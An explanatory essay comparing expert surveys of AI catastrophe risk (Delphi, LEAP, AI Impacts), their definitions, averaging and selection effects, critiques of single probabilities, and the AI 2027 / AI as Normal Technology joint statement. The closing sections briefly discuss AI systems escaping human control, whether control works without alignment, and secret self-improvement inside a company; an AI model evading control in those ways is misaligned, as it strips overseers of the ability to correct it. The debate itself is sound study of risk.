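Researchers often use Delphi studies to build consensus, but these numbers average the answers of people who disagreed. Saeri and colleagues tested for consensus on other questions, such as who is responsible for reducing each risk. Most participants named the developers of general-purpose AI, along with governments and regulators. Saeri and colleagues did not test for consensus on severity, and they note that experts diverged sharply over how likely a catastrophe is.

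They also didn't ask how likely it is that at least one of the 24 catastrophes happens. Suppose that 18 risks have a 10% chance each. If all 18 are the same disaster under different labels, the chance of at least one is 10%. If they are independent, it is $1 - 0.9^{18}$, or about 85%. The labels certainly overlap, since an AI that helps someone make a bioweapon belongs under both dangerous capabilities and weapons. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) sensibly used the low figure, "at least a 10 per cent chance of more than one million deaths", but the same sentence listed huge financial losses or a global collapse of democracy as alternatives, so the figure is for any of the three outcomes and not for deaths alone.

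### A panel that answers every month

The lower figures come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asks the same people new questions roughly every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers chose 339 experts whom a policymaker might plausibly consult. The organisers drew up lists of highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, staff at AI companies and researchers at policy institutes. LEAP also surveys superforecasters and members of the public.

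Most questions come with background data and resolution criteria. LEAP pays people to take part and, like the tournament, uses a proper scoring rule to set rewards on questions that will resolve soon enough. Participants also explain their answers in writing. In the first three surveys, the experts' explanations averaged 92 words, and the median expert spent 44 minutes on each survey.

The ninth wave of the survey ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026 and asked for several conditional forecasts. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid scenario, it can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

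### Matching the definitions

The next table compares the two surveys with an older one by AI Impacts, a research group that has polled published AI researchers since 2016. LEAP has two columns because it also included a question about a much smaller disaster.

| | Delphi study | LEAP, catastrophe | LEAP, smaller event | AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What counts | Over 1 million deaths, or over $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale harm to things like privacy or democracy | More than a tenth of humanity dies within five years | At least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment |
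| Deadline | September 2030 | 2030 | 2050 | None |
| Condition | No new AI-specific precautions | Slow or rapid progress by 2030 | None | None |
| Date of survey | September to November 2025 | May and June 2026 | May and June 2026 | October 2023 |
| Answer | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks | 0.08% (slow), 1% (rapid) | 62% | 5% |
| Type of average | Mean | Median | Median | Median |

LEAP's definition of a catastrophe requires the deaths of a tenth of humanity, or more than 800 million people. That is about 800 times the Delphi study's death threshold, and an event can meet that study's definition without killing anyone. MIT FutureTech, which worked on the Delphi study, listed ten kinds of harm and told participants to use the highest severity level that applied. A collapse of infrastructure that left several countries without power would count as catastrophic, as would a global loss of privacy.

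Some participants may also have added up losses across years, because the question asked about harm "over the next 5 years". One thought it would be hard, even with precautions, to keep the cost of discriminatory AI below $20 billion a year, which would total $100 billion in five years. LEAP's smaller disaster has to be an event rather than losses that build up over time.

Someone could therefore give the Delphi study's catastrophe a 21% chance and LEAP's a 1% chance without contradiction, if they thought about one in twenty catastrophes of the Delphi kind would kill a tenth of humanity. Saeri and colleagues make a similar point about the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier studies, which used stricter definitions and produced estimates of 0.01% to 0.35% for 2030.

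LEAP's smaller event is a better match. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave it a 62% chance of happening by 2050 and, if it does happen, a 25% chance of happening by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16% by 2031, though this is rough because the product of two medians need not be the median of the products. Forecasters most often expected such an event to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. The 16% falls inside the Delphi study's range for its worst risks, which removes most of the apparent contradiction.

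### The difference that remains

The surveys still disagree somewhat despite this match. LEAP's smaller event requires only 50 deaths, far fewer than a million, and any kind of AI risk can cause it. A group that shared the LEAP experts' views should therefore have given the Delphi study's physical and financial catastrophes less than 16%. Instead, the Delphi participants gave 21% to weapons and cyberattacks alone. Some of that 21% may represent intangible harms, such as the collapse of democracy, but nobody can separate them because participants gave one answer for all ten kinds of harm.

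The conditions account for part of the difference. The Delphi study's business-as-usual scenario ruled out new precautions, while LEAP's experts were free to expect them, and some did expect early disasters to bring protective rules. With pragmatic mitigations, the Delphi participants' figure for weapons and cyberattacks falls to 12%. LEAP's experts were less worried even though they answered at least six months later, after Anthropic had withheld Mythos, which one might have expected to make them more worried.

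The choice of average could matter more than either. Suppose five experts answer 1%, 2%, 5%, 20% and 70%. Their median is 5%, but their mean is almost 20%, because one very high answer can raise the mean a lot while hardly affecting the median. Real answers about AI risk are similarly lopsided. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% on AI Impacts' question. If the Delphi answers were equally lopsided, the 21% would correspond to a median between 6% and 7%, and the Delphi participants would look *less* worried than LEAP's experts.

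That is only a guess about the shape of the answers, but anyone can check it against the data Saeri and colleagues have published. Using means was reasonable because when everyone splits 100 points among five levels, the means also add up to 100, whereas the medians may not. Murphy and colleagues use means for the same reason when LEAP's participants divide 100% among scenarios.

### Separating speed from danger

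LEAP also asked about later dates. The table shows the median expert's estimates for the larger catastrophe.

| AI-caused catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Rapid progress multiplies the risk by about twelve for 2030 and by five for the later dates. The ratio may shrink because the scenarios only describe progress up to 2030. If AI is still just a good assistant in 2030, people have another seventy years to build something more dangerous.

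The 10% for 2100 is close to the 12% that AI experts gave in the 2022 tournament, which used the same definition of a catastrophe but assumed no particular speed of AI progress. In the rapid scenario, the median LEAP expert put the chance of a catastrophe from *any* cause by 2100 at 15% and attributed about two-thirds of that risk to AI. In the slow scenario, AI's share was about 30%. Experts who gave AI a large share argued that it is becoming so entangled with other dangers that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought the other dangers were substantial even without AI.

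Conditional forecasts help because two people can disagree about AI risk for different reasons. In this invented example, progress is either slow or rapid, and the last column is the average of the two risks, weighted by how likely the person thinks each scenario is.

| | Chance of rapid progress | Risk by 2100 if rapid | Risk by 2100 if slow | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 60% | 10% | 2% | 6.8% |
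| Bob | 5% | 10% | 2% | 2.4% |
| Cara | 60% | 3.3% | 1% | 2.4% |

A survey that asked only for the overall risk would put Bob and Cara on the same side against Ann. But Ann and Bob agree about how dangerous AI would be at either speed, and disagree only about which speed to expect. They should know the speed by the end of 2030, and if progress has been rapid, Bob will move to 10% and join Ann. Cara already expects rapid progress, so seeing it happen would leave her at 3.3%. Ann would need evidence about how dangerous rapid progress is to change Cara's mind.

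LEAP collects forecasts of speed separately. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that LEAP asked in its previous wave when the rapid scenario would arrive. In 2025, it had also asked how likely each scenario was, though a commenter on *Introducing LEAP* objected that the announcement had misreported the answers. The Delphi study included no such questions, so a participant who gave a 20% chance of catastrophe may have been expecting very capable AI by 2030 or only careless use of today's AI.

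Conditional forecasts don't show how much of the dispute is about speed. LEAP's figures are median forecasts for two scenarios, and they don't show how widely experts disagree within each. The tournament suggests that they disagree a lot, since its two groups stayed far apart even when both assumed that AGI was coming. Experts told to imagine rapid progress may also imagine a fierce race between countries, and part of the extra risk would then come from the race rather than from speed.

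### What published AI researchers say

AI Impacts' latest published survey on risk is from 2023, and Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues describe it in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024). They wrote to about 20,000 people who had published in six leading AI venues, and 2,778 replied. AI Impacts ran another survey in 2024, but the results were still "coming soon" in October 2025.

The survey randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of its question about extinction or disempowerment. The version that asked about future AI advances in general produced the 5% median, and adding "within the next 100 years" also gave 5%. The third version asked only about cases in which humans fail to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. These answers would be inconsistent if they came from one person, because losing control is only one way AI advances could lead to extinction.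 Random assignment should have made the three groups similar, so the wording probably affected the answers. Depending on the version, between 41% and 51% of respondents put the chance above 10%.

The two surveys' numbers aren't directly comparable, because LEAP asked about mass deaths and AI Impacts asked about extinction or a permanent loss of power. The surveys therefore don't necessarily agree just because AI Impacts' 5% falls between LEAP's 2% and 10% for 2100. Katja Grace, the AI Impacts survey's leader, concedes in its *FAQ* that it isn't clear how much of the 5% is literal extinction.

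### Who chose to answer

Selection can greatly affect such numbers. Before a public event about AI risk at Harvard, organisers asked the audience a slightly altered version of AI Impacts' general question. The mean answer was 50.5%, about three times the mean among the published researchers. People who attend such an event are likely to be unusually worried, though the gap of more than two years between the survey and the event may also have contributed to the difference.

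Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined an invitation to take the AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. He told *Scientific American* for its article "AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks" that many of them took the perspective of an "AI-doomer". If others declined for the same reason, the survey would be missing sceptics.

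In a discussion of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano worked out how much this could matter. Suppose that 40% of respondents give at least a 10% chance of something like extinction, but that such people are three times as likely to respond as everyone else. If their true share of the field is $x$, then

$$\frac{3x}{3x + (1-x)} = 0.4$$

and $x$ is about 18%, which Christiano rounds to 20%. The survey would have doubled the apparent number of worried researchers, but they would still be a substantial minority.

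Grace doubts that the bias is nearly that large. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of people who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit because they objected to the questions about extinction. Her best evidence comes from respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. They are unlikely to have taken part out of concern about AI risk, and their median answer was also 5%.

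This is a good answer to the charge that worried people produced the headline result. It does less to rule out Dietterich's kind of refusal, since people who refuse because of firm doubts are missing from both the full sample and the subgroup. And if people who can barely remember considering the subject give the same answer as everyone else, the 5% may not reflect much expertise. Grace wouldn't use the answers as reliable forecasts in any case. She thinks they are useful mainly because they disprove the claim that nobody who works in AI is worried.

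LEAP's response rate was 7%, lower than AI Impacts' 15%. Of the 4,013 people on its four expanded lists, 280 completed at least one survey. Murphy and colleagues tried to correct for this by giving more weight to under-represented groups, based on traits including age, experience, employment at a top AI company and ties to effective altruism. About 14% of their original target group had ties to effective altruism, under a deliberately broad definition. The corrections hardly changed the results, which is reassuring about the traits they measured. But the corrections can't show whether, among economists of the same age and background, those who find AI more impressive were more likely to join.

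The Delphi study is the most exposed to selection bias. Of its 272 participants, 163 came from the 826 invitations its organisers could track. The organisers also recruited through professional networks and a public form on which people could nominate themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than other experts. They also acknowledge that specialists' probabilities may be less well calibrated than those of proven forecasters, but argue that a generalist couldn't tell 24 technical risks apart.

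That is a fair reason to ask specialists, but letting people rate only their own subjects selects them a second time, because people who study a danger tend to take it seriously. This second selection doesn't always push a risk up the list. Overreliance on AI ranked only twentieth for severity among participants who knew the subject, but eighth when all 272 participants could pick their top three concerns from the full list. The second selection also means that some figures come from very few people. For example, the 12% chance of an environmental catastrophe even with precautions is the average answer of 34 participants.

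## Whether one percentage can express AI risk

Every survey described so far asked people to express their view of AI risk as a percentage. These percentages may be unreliable. In the 2022 tournament's survey of the public, the median estimate of the chance of AI-caused extinction fell from 2% to one in 30 million when the organisers asked the same people again.

### Two per cent or one in 30 million

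The 912 respondents were college graduates from Prolific, a website that pays people to take surveys. The second time, the organisers showed them ten examples of known odds, including a coin landing tails (1 in 2), dying from lightning at some point in one's life (1 in 300,000) and a newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million). They also changed the answer format, asking people to fill in the X in "a 1-in-X chance" instead of giving a percentage.

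| Median estimate for 2100 | In per cent | As "1 in X", with examples | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

A difference this large would outweigh every other factor in a cost-benefit analysis. With 8 billion people alive, a 2% chance of extinction means 160 million expected deaths, while a chance of one in 30 million means fewer than 300. The second answer is also strangely low. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues put the annual risk of death from an earthquake in the United States at 1 in 9 million. Taken literally, the second answer means the median respondent thought AI was less likely to kill everyone by 2100 than an earthquake was to kill a given American within a year.

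Ezra Karger's explanation to 80,000 Hours was that people who name a small number often don't know the difference between 2% and one in 300,000. On a percentage scale they are likely to pick 1, 2 or 5, since one in 30 million would be 0.0000033%. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) suggests using frequencies for chances below 1%, because percentages that small need decimals. But it warns against comparing "1 in X" figures, since some readers think 1 in 700 is a bigger risk than 1 in 500. The medians show no sign of that mistake, because X was correctly larger for AI-caused extinction than for extinction from any cause.

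The format and the examples changed together, so nobody can say how much each contributed. The examples clearly had some effect, since several people copied the lowest one. A cleaner test would show one group the rare events in per cent (lightning would be about 0.0003%) and ask another group to answer in the form "1 in X" after seeing only common events, such as a die landing on five.

As a remedy, Karger proposes testing different ways of asking on questions with known answers. Records show how many Americans die each year from bee stings or lightning, so researchers can ask about those deaths in several ways and see which produces the most accurate answers. Pavel Atanasov was leading an experiment of this kind in 2024, and early results from a few hundred people suggested that the way of asking affected accuracy. However, a method could do well on bee stings just by lowering every answer,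 which would make it less accurate for an event whose true chance is 10%. Atanasov's experiment also includes events of middling probability, which should help researchers detect this flaw.

The percentage format probably matters most to people who haven't thought much about AI risk and want to say "small". Superforecasters and experts seem less likely to be swayed by it. A median of 0.38% suggests that respondents were comfortable with decimals, and one sceptic in the adversarial collaboration went as low as 0.0001%. Someone who has argued for weeks that the risk is 25% is also unlikely to have meant one in a million.

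### What LEAP's 23% meant

In the first release of their 2025 paper on LEAP, Murphy and colleagues reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would most closely match a "rapid" scenario. They contrasted this with AI company leaders' predictions of human-level or superhuman AI by 2026 to 2029. Gizmodo, in *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, reported that experts gave the tech leaders' timeline only a 23% chance.

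LEAP's form described slow, moderate and rapid progress and asked what percentage of LEAP's panellists would choose each, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The answer is a forecast of a vote share, not the probability that a scenario will occur. Similarly, a pollster can expect a candidate to get 55% of the vote and put the chance of victory at 90%.

Suppose Ann thinks there is a 51% chance that AI will advance so dramatically by 2030 that every panellist will choose "rapid", and a 49% chance that it will stall so badly that none will. She therefore expects the vote for "rapid" to be either 100% or 0%, with 100% slightly more likely. She should write 100% if she reads the question as a request for the most likely result, but she will write 51% if she reads it as an indirect request for her own probability.

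A panellist who wants the best score will also write 51%. According to the blogger titotal, LEAP scores these answers by squared error. Since Ann thinks the vote can only be 100% or 0%, this works like the Brier score. She should expect a penalty of about 0.25 for writing 51% and 0.49 for writing 100%.

So for someone like Ann, who expects the panel to be unanimous and understands the scoring, the vote share and the probability are the same number. They come apart when the panel might split or get it wrong. Let $p$ be an expert's own probability of rapid progress, $s_R$ the share of the panel that would choose "rapid" if progress really were rapid, and $s_N$ the share that would choose it anyway if progress were not. The best answer is then

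$$p\,s_R + (1-p)\,s_N$$

If rapid progress has a 23% chance, and the share is 90% with rapid progress and 20% without it, the best answer is about 36%. These figures are close to an example of titotal's. A reader who sees only the published 36% can learn little about the three figures behind it.

| Share choosing "rapid" if progress is rapid | Share choosing it if progress isn't | Own probability behind an answer of 23% |
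|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 23% |
| 90% | 20% | 4% |
| 70% | 5% | 28% |

Someone could also give this answer if they are sure that progress will fall between moderate and rapid, and expect about a quarter of the panel to call it rapid.

Nobody knows how many panellists worked through the question's wording. The descriptions of the three scenarios made it three and a half pages long, with no reminder at the end of what panellists were supposed to estimate. David Mathers, a superforecaster on the panel, later said he had misread it. Titotal thinks many others probably gave their own probability of rapid progress too. If all the panellists did, the original report was accurate by luck. But if some gave a probability and others a vote share, the average of 23% mixes two different quantities, and rewording the report can't separate them.

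### The critics and the correction

Yarrow Bouchard, who first noticed the problem, had three complaints about the question. The first was that some of the institute's statements left out the words "best match". A person can pick "rapid" as the closest of three descriptions without expecting everything in it, such as AI that writes Pulitzer-worthy novels and independently finds cures for cancer. The institute quickly accepted this point. The second was that votes had been confused with probabilities, a point Bouchard and titotal pressed over several exchanges.

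The third complaint was that even the slow scenario assumed a lot of progress, including robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher in some homes. Forecasters on the website Metaculus didn't expect a reliable general household robot until 2032. Panellists who expected less progress than the slow scenario had no lower option, and might have answered differently if the scale had started lower. One of LEAP's organisers replied that "best match" covers slower futures too, and that some panellists thought the slow scenario had already arrived. This answers the complaint about missing options, but the three descriptions may still have influenced what panellists saw as normal progress.

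The institute rewrote the passages in its paper and announcement to say that the average expert thinks 23% of LEAP panellists will choose the rapid scenario. Karger also told titotal that several pieces of evidence supported each of the paper's main findings, and that this error did not greatly affect them. Titotal accepted that the rest of the paper stood, but pointed out that only a handful of the 18 questions concerned AI progress in general. The question about the rapid scenario came closest to asking whether AI would transform the world within a few years, so it was likely to make headlines.

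### When a later vote is still useful

The institute had good reason to ask about a vote, because even in 2030 people may disagree about whether progress since 2025 was moderate or rapid, and no measurement can settle the question. If LEAP had asked only for each expert's own probability, it could never have scored the answers. The panel's verdict will give LEAP something to score the forecasts against, which makes this a form of intersubjective resolution. Unlike reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters predict each other's forecasts straight away, this method uses judges who will have seen what happened.

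A vote also limits one eccentric judge's influence. In Karger's example, a stubborn panellist called Bob will say that progress was rapid whatever happens. Asking Bob what his peers will say makes him think about a group he can't control, and LEAP can reward him for predicting correctly. One commenter on titotal's post added that people who would be embarrassed to state their own view may answer honestly when asked about other people.

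Titotal replied that a single question can't separate Bob's view of AI from his view of the panel. One expert may say 50% because he thinks rapid progress is as likely as not and the panel will recognise it. Another may say 50% because he thinks the panellists vote at random. Titotal would first ask for each expert's own probabilities, then add at least one question that LEAP can score, such as how likely each scenario is to win the most votes, or how many panellists will agree with the expert if rapid progress does arrive. The survey would be longer, but LEAP would learn what experts believe and still have forecasts to check.

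The vote works best when it is paired with a direct question and informed people will largely agree on what happened. If AI is doing most of the world's research in 2030, hardly anyone will call progress slow. The method is weakest for intermediate outcomes, where a 50-50 split could reflect how the panel interprets the word "moderate" more than anything about AI. It also requires that the panel still exist and take the job seriously, so it is much easier to use a vote to judge progress by 2030 than the chance of extinction by 2100.

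### Belief and plausibility

In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology objects to asking only for a probability, however careful the wording. He argues that a probability is good at expressing randomness, such as which side of a die will land face up, but bad at expressing ignorance, such as not knowing what is on the sides. He thinks most of the uncertainty about AI is ignorance.

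Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die of which you have seen three sides. One has a star and two are blank. The other three could have anything on them. You can be 1/6 certain of rolling a star, because you know of one star. Lohn calls this your *belief*. The *plausibility* of a star is 4/6, because as many as four sides could have stars. If somebody insists on a probability, you might answer 1/3, because a third of the sides you have seen have stars.

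These terms come from Dempster–Shafer theory, a branch of mathematics that lets evidence count for a claim, against it or for neither. Lohn writes an expert's view of AI catastrophe as three numbers that add up to one: certainty that it will happen ($C$), certainty that it won't ($N$) and ignorance ($I$). The die is $[1/6,\ 2/6,\ 3/6]$. Then

$$\text{belief} = C, \qquad \text{plausibility} = C + I = 1 - N, \qquad \text{probability} = \frac{C}{C+N}$$

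In ordinary probability, being 80% sure that someone is guilty means being 20% sure that they are innocent. But suppose the only evidence is an accusation from a witness who is reliable 80% of the time. The accusation gives 80% support to guilt and none to innocence, because it could still happen to be true even if the witness is being unreliable.

Lohn applies this to the adversarial collaboration, where the sceptics' median estimate started at 0.1% and the concerned group's at 25%. He shows that an expert who says 25% could mean very different things.

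| $[C, N, I]$ | Belief | Plausibility | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| [0.25, 0.75, 0] | 25% | 25% | The expert knows the odds, and they are 3 to 1 against |
| [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] | 0.1% | 99.7% | There is hardly any evidence, and it runs 3 to 1 against |
| [0.25, 0, 0.75] | 25% | 100% | There is some evidence for catastrophe and none against |

(In the last row the expert has said "probability" but meant belief, so the formula for probability doesn't apply.)

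The two groups could even have the same belief in catastrophe, meaning that they see equally little evidence that it will happen. If the sceptics' view is [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] and the concerned group's is [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998], the probabilities are 0.1% and 25%. The groups would disagree only about the evidence against catastrophe and how much remains unknown. Lohn offers this as a mathematical possibility, but he suspects from what the participants wrote that their beliefs in catastrophe also differed, because the concerned group saw evidence for catastrophe in the fate of species that met a more intelligent one.

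This example depends heavily on how Lohn turns three numbers into a probability. His formula leaves out the ignorance. Someone who split it evenly between catastrophe and no catastrophe would get 25% for the sceptics and 50% for the concerned group, shrinking the gap from 250-fold to twofold. An analyst therefore can't tell from the percentage alone what an expert meant, and has to ask the expert.

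### Adding experts together

The mathematics gets harder when an analyst combines several experts' views. Lohn imagines one expert who is 15% certain of catastrophe and another who is 20% certain, and considers what to do with the remaining 85% and 80%.

| What the rest means | Rule | Combined belief | Combined plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
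| Certainty of no catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |
| Certainty of no catastrophe, but each expert is only 30% reliable | Dempster's | 7.8% | 58% |

In the first row, two independent pieces of evidence point to catastrophe, and the chance that both fail to establish it is only $0.85 \times 0.8 = 0.68$. In the second and third rows, the experts contradict each other in 29% of the combinations. Dempster's rule discards the contradictory combinations and scales up the rest, while Yager's rule counts the contradictory ones as ignorance.

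All these results depend on the experts having independent evidence, but AI experts have mostly read the same papers. When experts share evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which behaves roughly like an average. Pooling the two opinions in the last row this way gives a combined belief of 5.2%. So the same pair of opinions can produce a belief anywhere from 3% to 32%, depending on choices the analyst makes before calculating. Lohn admits this is an important shortcoming.

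### The case for a single number

Defenders of probabilities can argue that governments must often act on unique dangers. Mellers and colleagues give the example of war with North Korea, for which there is no past frequency. Karger similarly argues that speakers at congressional hearings on AI risk already assume the risk is large enough to matter, but rarely say how large they think it is. If they gave a number, people who disagreed could say so and explain why. He compares this with surveys in which professional economic forecasters have reported their expectations for measures like inflation and unemployment since the 1960s.

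Verbal descriptions of risk can obscure large differences in probability. Karger recalls an interview in which Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about the risk of AI causing human extinction. Asked whether that meant she saw no chance of it, she said it wasn't zero, maybe 15%. Karger sees this as a sign that very intelligent people can be poorly calibrated about small probabilities. It is also a good argument for asking for a percentage, because a listener who heard only the word "optimist" would probably have guessed a far lower number.

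Probabilities can also be scored against outcomes, but the interval between belief and plausibility can be so wide that no outcome counts against it. If an expert assigns catastrophe a belief of 0.05% and a plausibility of 99.85%, as in Lohn's version of the concerned group, neither catastrophe nor survival would show that the expert was wrong. Lohn concedes that people may be less accurate with belief and plausibility than with probabilities, which analysts have practised for longer. He thinks they could also be more accurate, but there have been too few catastrophes to check. He treats accuracy as secondary to describing risk better.

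The width of the interval matters even more for decisions. Suppose a safety programme costs $1 billion and would prevent a $50 billion loss if a catastrophe were coming. It is worth funding if the probability of catastrophe is above 2%, so a government that trusts the sceptics' 0.1% will refuse and one that trusts the concerned group's 25% will pay. Belief of 0.05% is below that threshold and plausibility of 99.85% is above it. A government that acts on belief alone will wait for evidence that may come too late. One that acts on plausibility will pay to prevent every disaster that nobody has studied, because plausibility is 100% when there is no evidence. A government that picks a point in between has gone back to using a single probability. Lohn suggests that alarmingly high plausibility figures might motivate stronger policies, but they would also do so for invented dangers.

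*AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, by Narayanan and Kapoor, implies that a single percentage looks more useful than it is. Forecasters usually start from a reference class, a set of similar past events. Tetlock has argued that even an apparently unprecedented event belongs to one. A country leaving the euro, for example, could count as a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement or a forced currency conversion. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that AI-caused extinction is far more unusual than any of Tetlock's examples. People have tried animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as reference classes. The choice of class largely determines the estimate, because many species have died out but humanity survived the industrial revolution.

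This is a strong objection to putting 0.1% or 25% into the calculation about the safety programme and treating the result as a finding. It is a weaker objection to using the numbers to locate a disagreement. Participants in the adversarial collaboration stated probabilities, however shaky, before and after imagining each event. Without those numbers, the collaboration could not have discovered that its best crux would close about one percentage point of the gap.

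Forecasters can give a range when they predict a quantity. The median LEAP expert expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours in 2030 and saw a 75% chance that the figure would be at least 9%. Across all the questions that allowed such ranges, Murphy and colleagues found that about half of the variation came from individual experts' uncertainty and half from disagreement between experts. But an event such as extinction either happens or doesn't, so an expert can't give a range of outcomes for it.

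Lohn would have policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. Some of the researchers behind the tournament and the adversarial collaboration have since said that alternatives of this kind deserve more weight. Asking Lohn's questions in a repeat of the collaboration could show whether a sceptic's 0.1% estimate rests on positive reasons to expect safety or only on a lack of reasons to expect disaster. In the second case, new evidence should change the sceptic's mind much more easily.

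## A joint statement by the authors of AI 2027 and AI as Normal Technology

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor, who consider probabilities of AI catastrophe too unreliable to guide policy, explain why they expect AI to stay manageable. The Knight First Amendment Institute published the essay on 15 April 2025, and it later gave their newsletter its name. By coincidence, AI 2027 had come out two weeks earlier. Daniel Kokotajlo founded the AI Futures Project to write it after leaving OpenAI, and his team included the superforecaster Eli Lifland, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. Many readers treated the two documents as opposite ends of the debate, but in November 2025 people from both sides signed an essay about how much they agreed on.

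### Where the two arguments part

The argument behind AI 2027 has five steps:

1. AI becomes good enough at programming, and then at research, to do the work of an AI company's staff.
2. These systems build better ones, which speed up research again.
3. Progress accelerates rapidly, and superintelligence soon follows.
4. Superintelligence gets past the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies, so the world changes within years.
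5. Nobody yet knows how to make such systems reliably pursue human aims, so people may lose control of them.

Narayanan and Kapoor start from how people took up earlier technologies, such as electricity:

1. AI helps or harms people when they use it, and not when a laboratory develops it.
2. Before that happens, companies have to turn AI methods into products, users have to learn to use them, and organisations and laws have to adapt.
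3. Each of these stages has its own speed limit.
4. Many of the limits lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.
5. The big changes therefore take decades, which gives people many chances to steer them.

The two sides disagree about whether AI that improves itself can remove the obstacles in its way. Kokotajlo's team thinks it can. Narayanan and Kapoor think a better design doesn't help with a bottleneck that has nothing to do with design. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they give the example of air traffic control, which still runs on mid-20th-century technology although everyone can see the harm the delay does. They expect a similar limit on developing very capable AI, because they think it would have to learn from real-world use.

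The two sides don't agree that self-improvement is the crux of their disagreement. Scott Alexander, who also worked on *AI 2027*, was surprised that *AI as Normal Technology* hardly mentioned it. Narayanan and Kapoor had seen little reason to discuss it because they didn't expect it to produce superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of their theses, including the claim that people can keep AI safe by controlling it, without first solving alignment.

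That thesis matters a great deal for the risk of catastrophe. Narayanan and Kapoor write that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard", but Kokotajlo's team expects controls other than alignment to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor say their arguments about safety and about the economy are largely separate, so someone could agree with them that AI will spread slowly and still fear losing control of it.

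### Two days in search of a disagreement

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where Lohn works, hosted a two-day workshop. Participants including Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI 2027 team and the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini looked for near-term questions on which the two sides strongly disagreed, and were surprised to find none. Carlini then drafted a statement of what the two sides agreed on, and Kapoor, Narayanan, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen revised it until it represented their views. Asterisk published it in November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

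Two of the statement's eleven points depend on whether "strong AGI" exists. The co-authors define it as AI that can learn, adapt, work alone and coordinate at least as well as top humans, and can do virtually everything people do, but faster and cheaper. They agree that AI is a normal technology before strong AGI exists, and that things will not be normal at all if someone develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade.

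A rule that computer engineers call Amdahl's law helps to explain how people with such different expectations could sign both statements. If AI does a share $f$ of the work of AI research, and does it $s$ times as fast as people, research as a whole speeds up by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{(1-f) + f/s}$$

Suppose $s$ is 100. If AI does a third of the work, research goes about 1.5 times as fast. If it does 90%, research goes about 9 times as fast, and if it does everything, 100 times. Most of the gain comes from automating the last 10%, because research then no longer has to wait for humans. In *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, the blogger dynomight (2026) describes the early part of this curve. AI can often do in minutes what used to take dynomight hours, but it raises dynomight's productivity in mathematics by only about 50%, because it is still bad at other parts of the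 work.

Kokotajlo's team expects AI to take over the remaining work fairly soon. Narayanan and Kapoor expect that AI won't be able to speed up some of it, such as finding out what happens when people use a system.

The agreement about strong AGI is partly a matter of definition, since a technology that does everything better than people could hardly be normal. But Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that if strong AGI arrived within a decade, their view would have failed or would no longer be useful. The two sides might still disagree about whether it had arrived, because Narayanan and Kapoor regard AGI as a property of a system and its environment together, and so don't think a laboratory alone could produce it.

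The co-authors thought that by 2027 or 2028, AI might beat human experts on every capability benchmark that developers had used to present GPT-5, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5. Narayanan and Kapoor doubted that this would mean much, because they think the benchmarks are poor measures of the abilities they are meant to test. They expect humans to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. None of the co-authors would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, AI still couldn't reliably book a flight to Paris. They also agreed that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and that the world would look much the same early that year as it did in 2025, though Kokotajlo's team agreed "only barely". The team's median dates for strong AGI were 2030 (Kokotajlo), 2033 (Larsen) and 2035 (Lifland).

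All six want people to treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and to keep current systems from controlling things like nuclear weapons and data centres on their own. They want developers to disclose their safety measures, independent auditors to test models during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. They agree that the spread of AI through the economy is generally good, and that a secret burst of AI self-improvement inside a company would be dangerous.

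The list omits the most contested policy, slowing AI down. In April 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that drastic measures against superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turned out to be a normal technology. Kokotajlo's team now considers it urgent to slow AI down, ideally through an industry-wide pause.

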